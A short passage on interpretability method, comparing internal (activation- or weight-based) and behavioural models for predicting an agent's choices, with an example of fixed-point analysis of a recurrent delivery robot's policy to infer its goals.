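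If the internal model simply runs the network to its final layer in the new maze, it will predict the next action perfectly without explaining anything. Predicting a choice 20 steps ahead from activity on the first step avoids this problem, as does predicting from the weights alone. The behavioural model also needs as much data and tuning as the internal model. Otherwise the internal model may predict better only because more effort went into it.

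For a recurrent policy, population dynamics could supply the internal model. A delivery robot's activity might settle into one of two stable regions, and the auditor might think one goes with avoiding people and the other with reaching the door quickly. Fixed-point analysis can then estimate which inputs push the state from one region to the other. The auditor can use that estimate to predict how close a person must stand before the robot gives way in an untested corridor. If a model of the robot's past routes predicts that distance just as well, finding the two regions has added nothing to what the auditor knows about the robot's goal.
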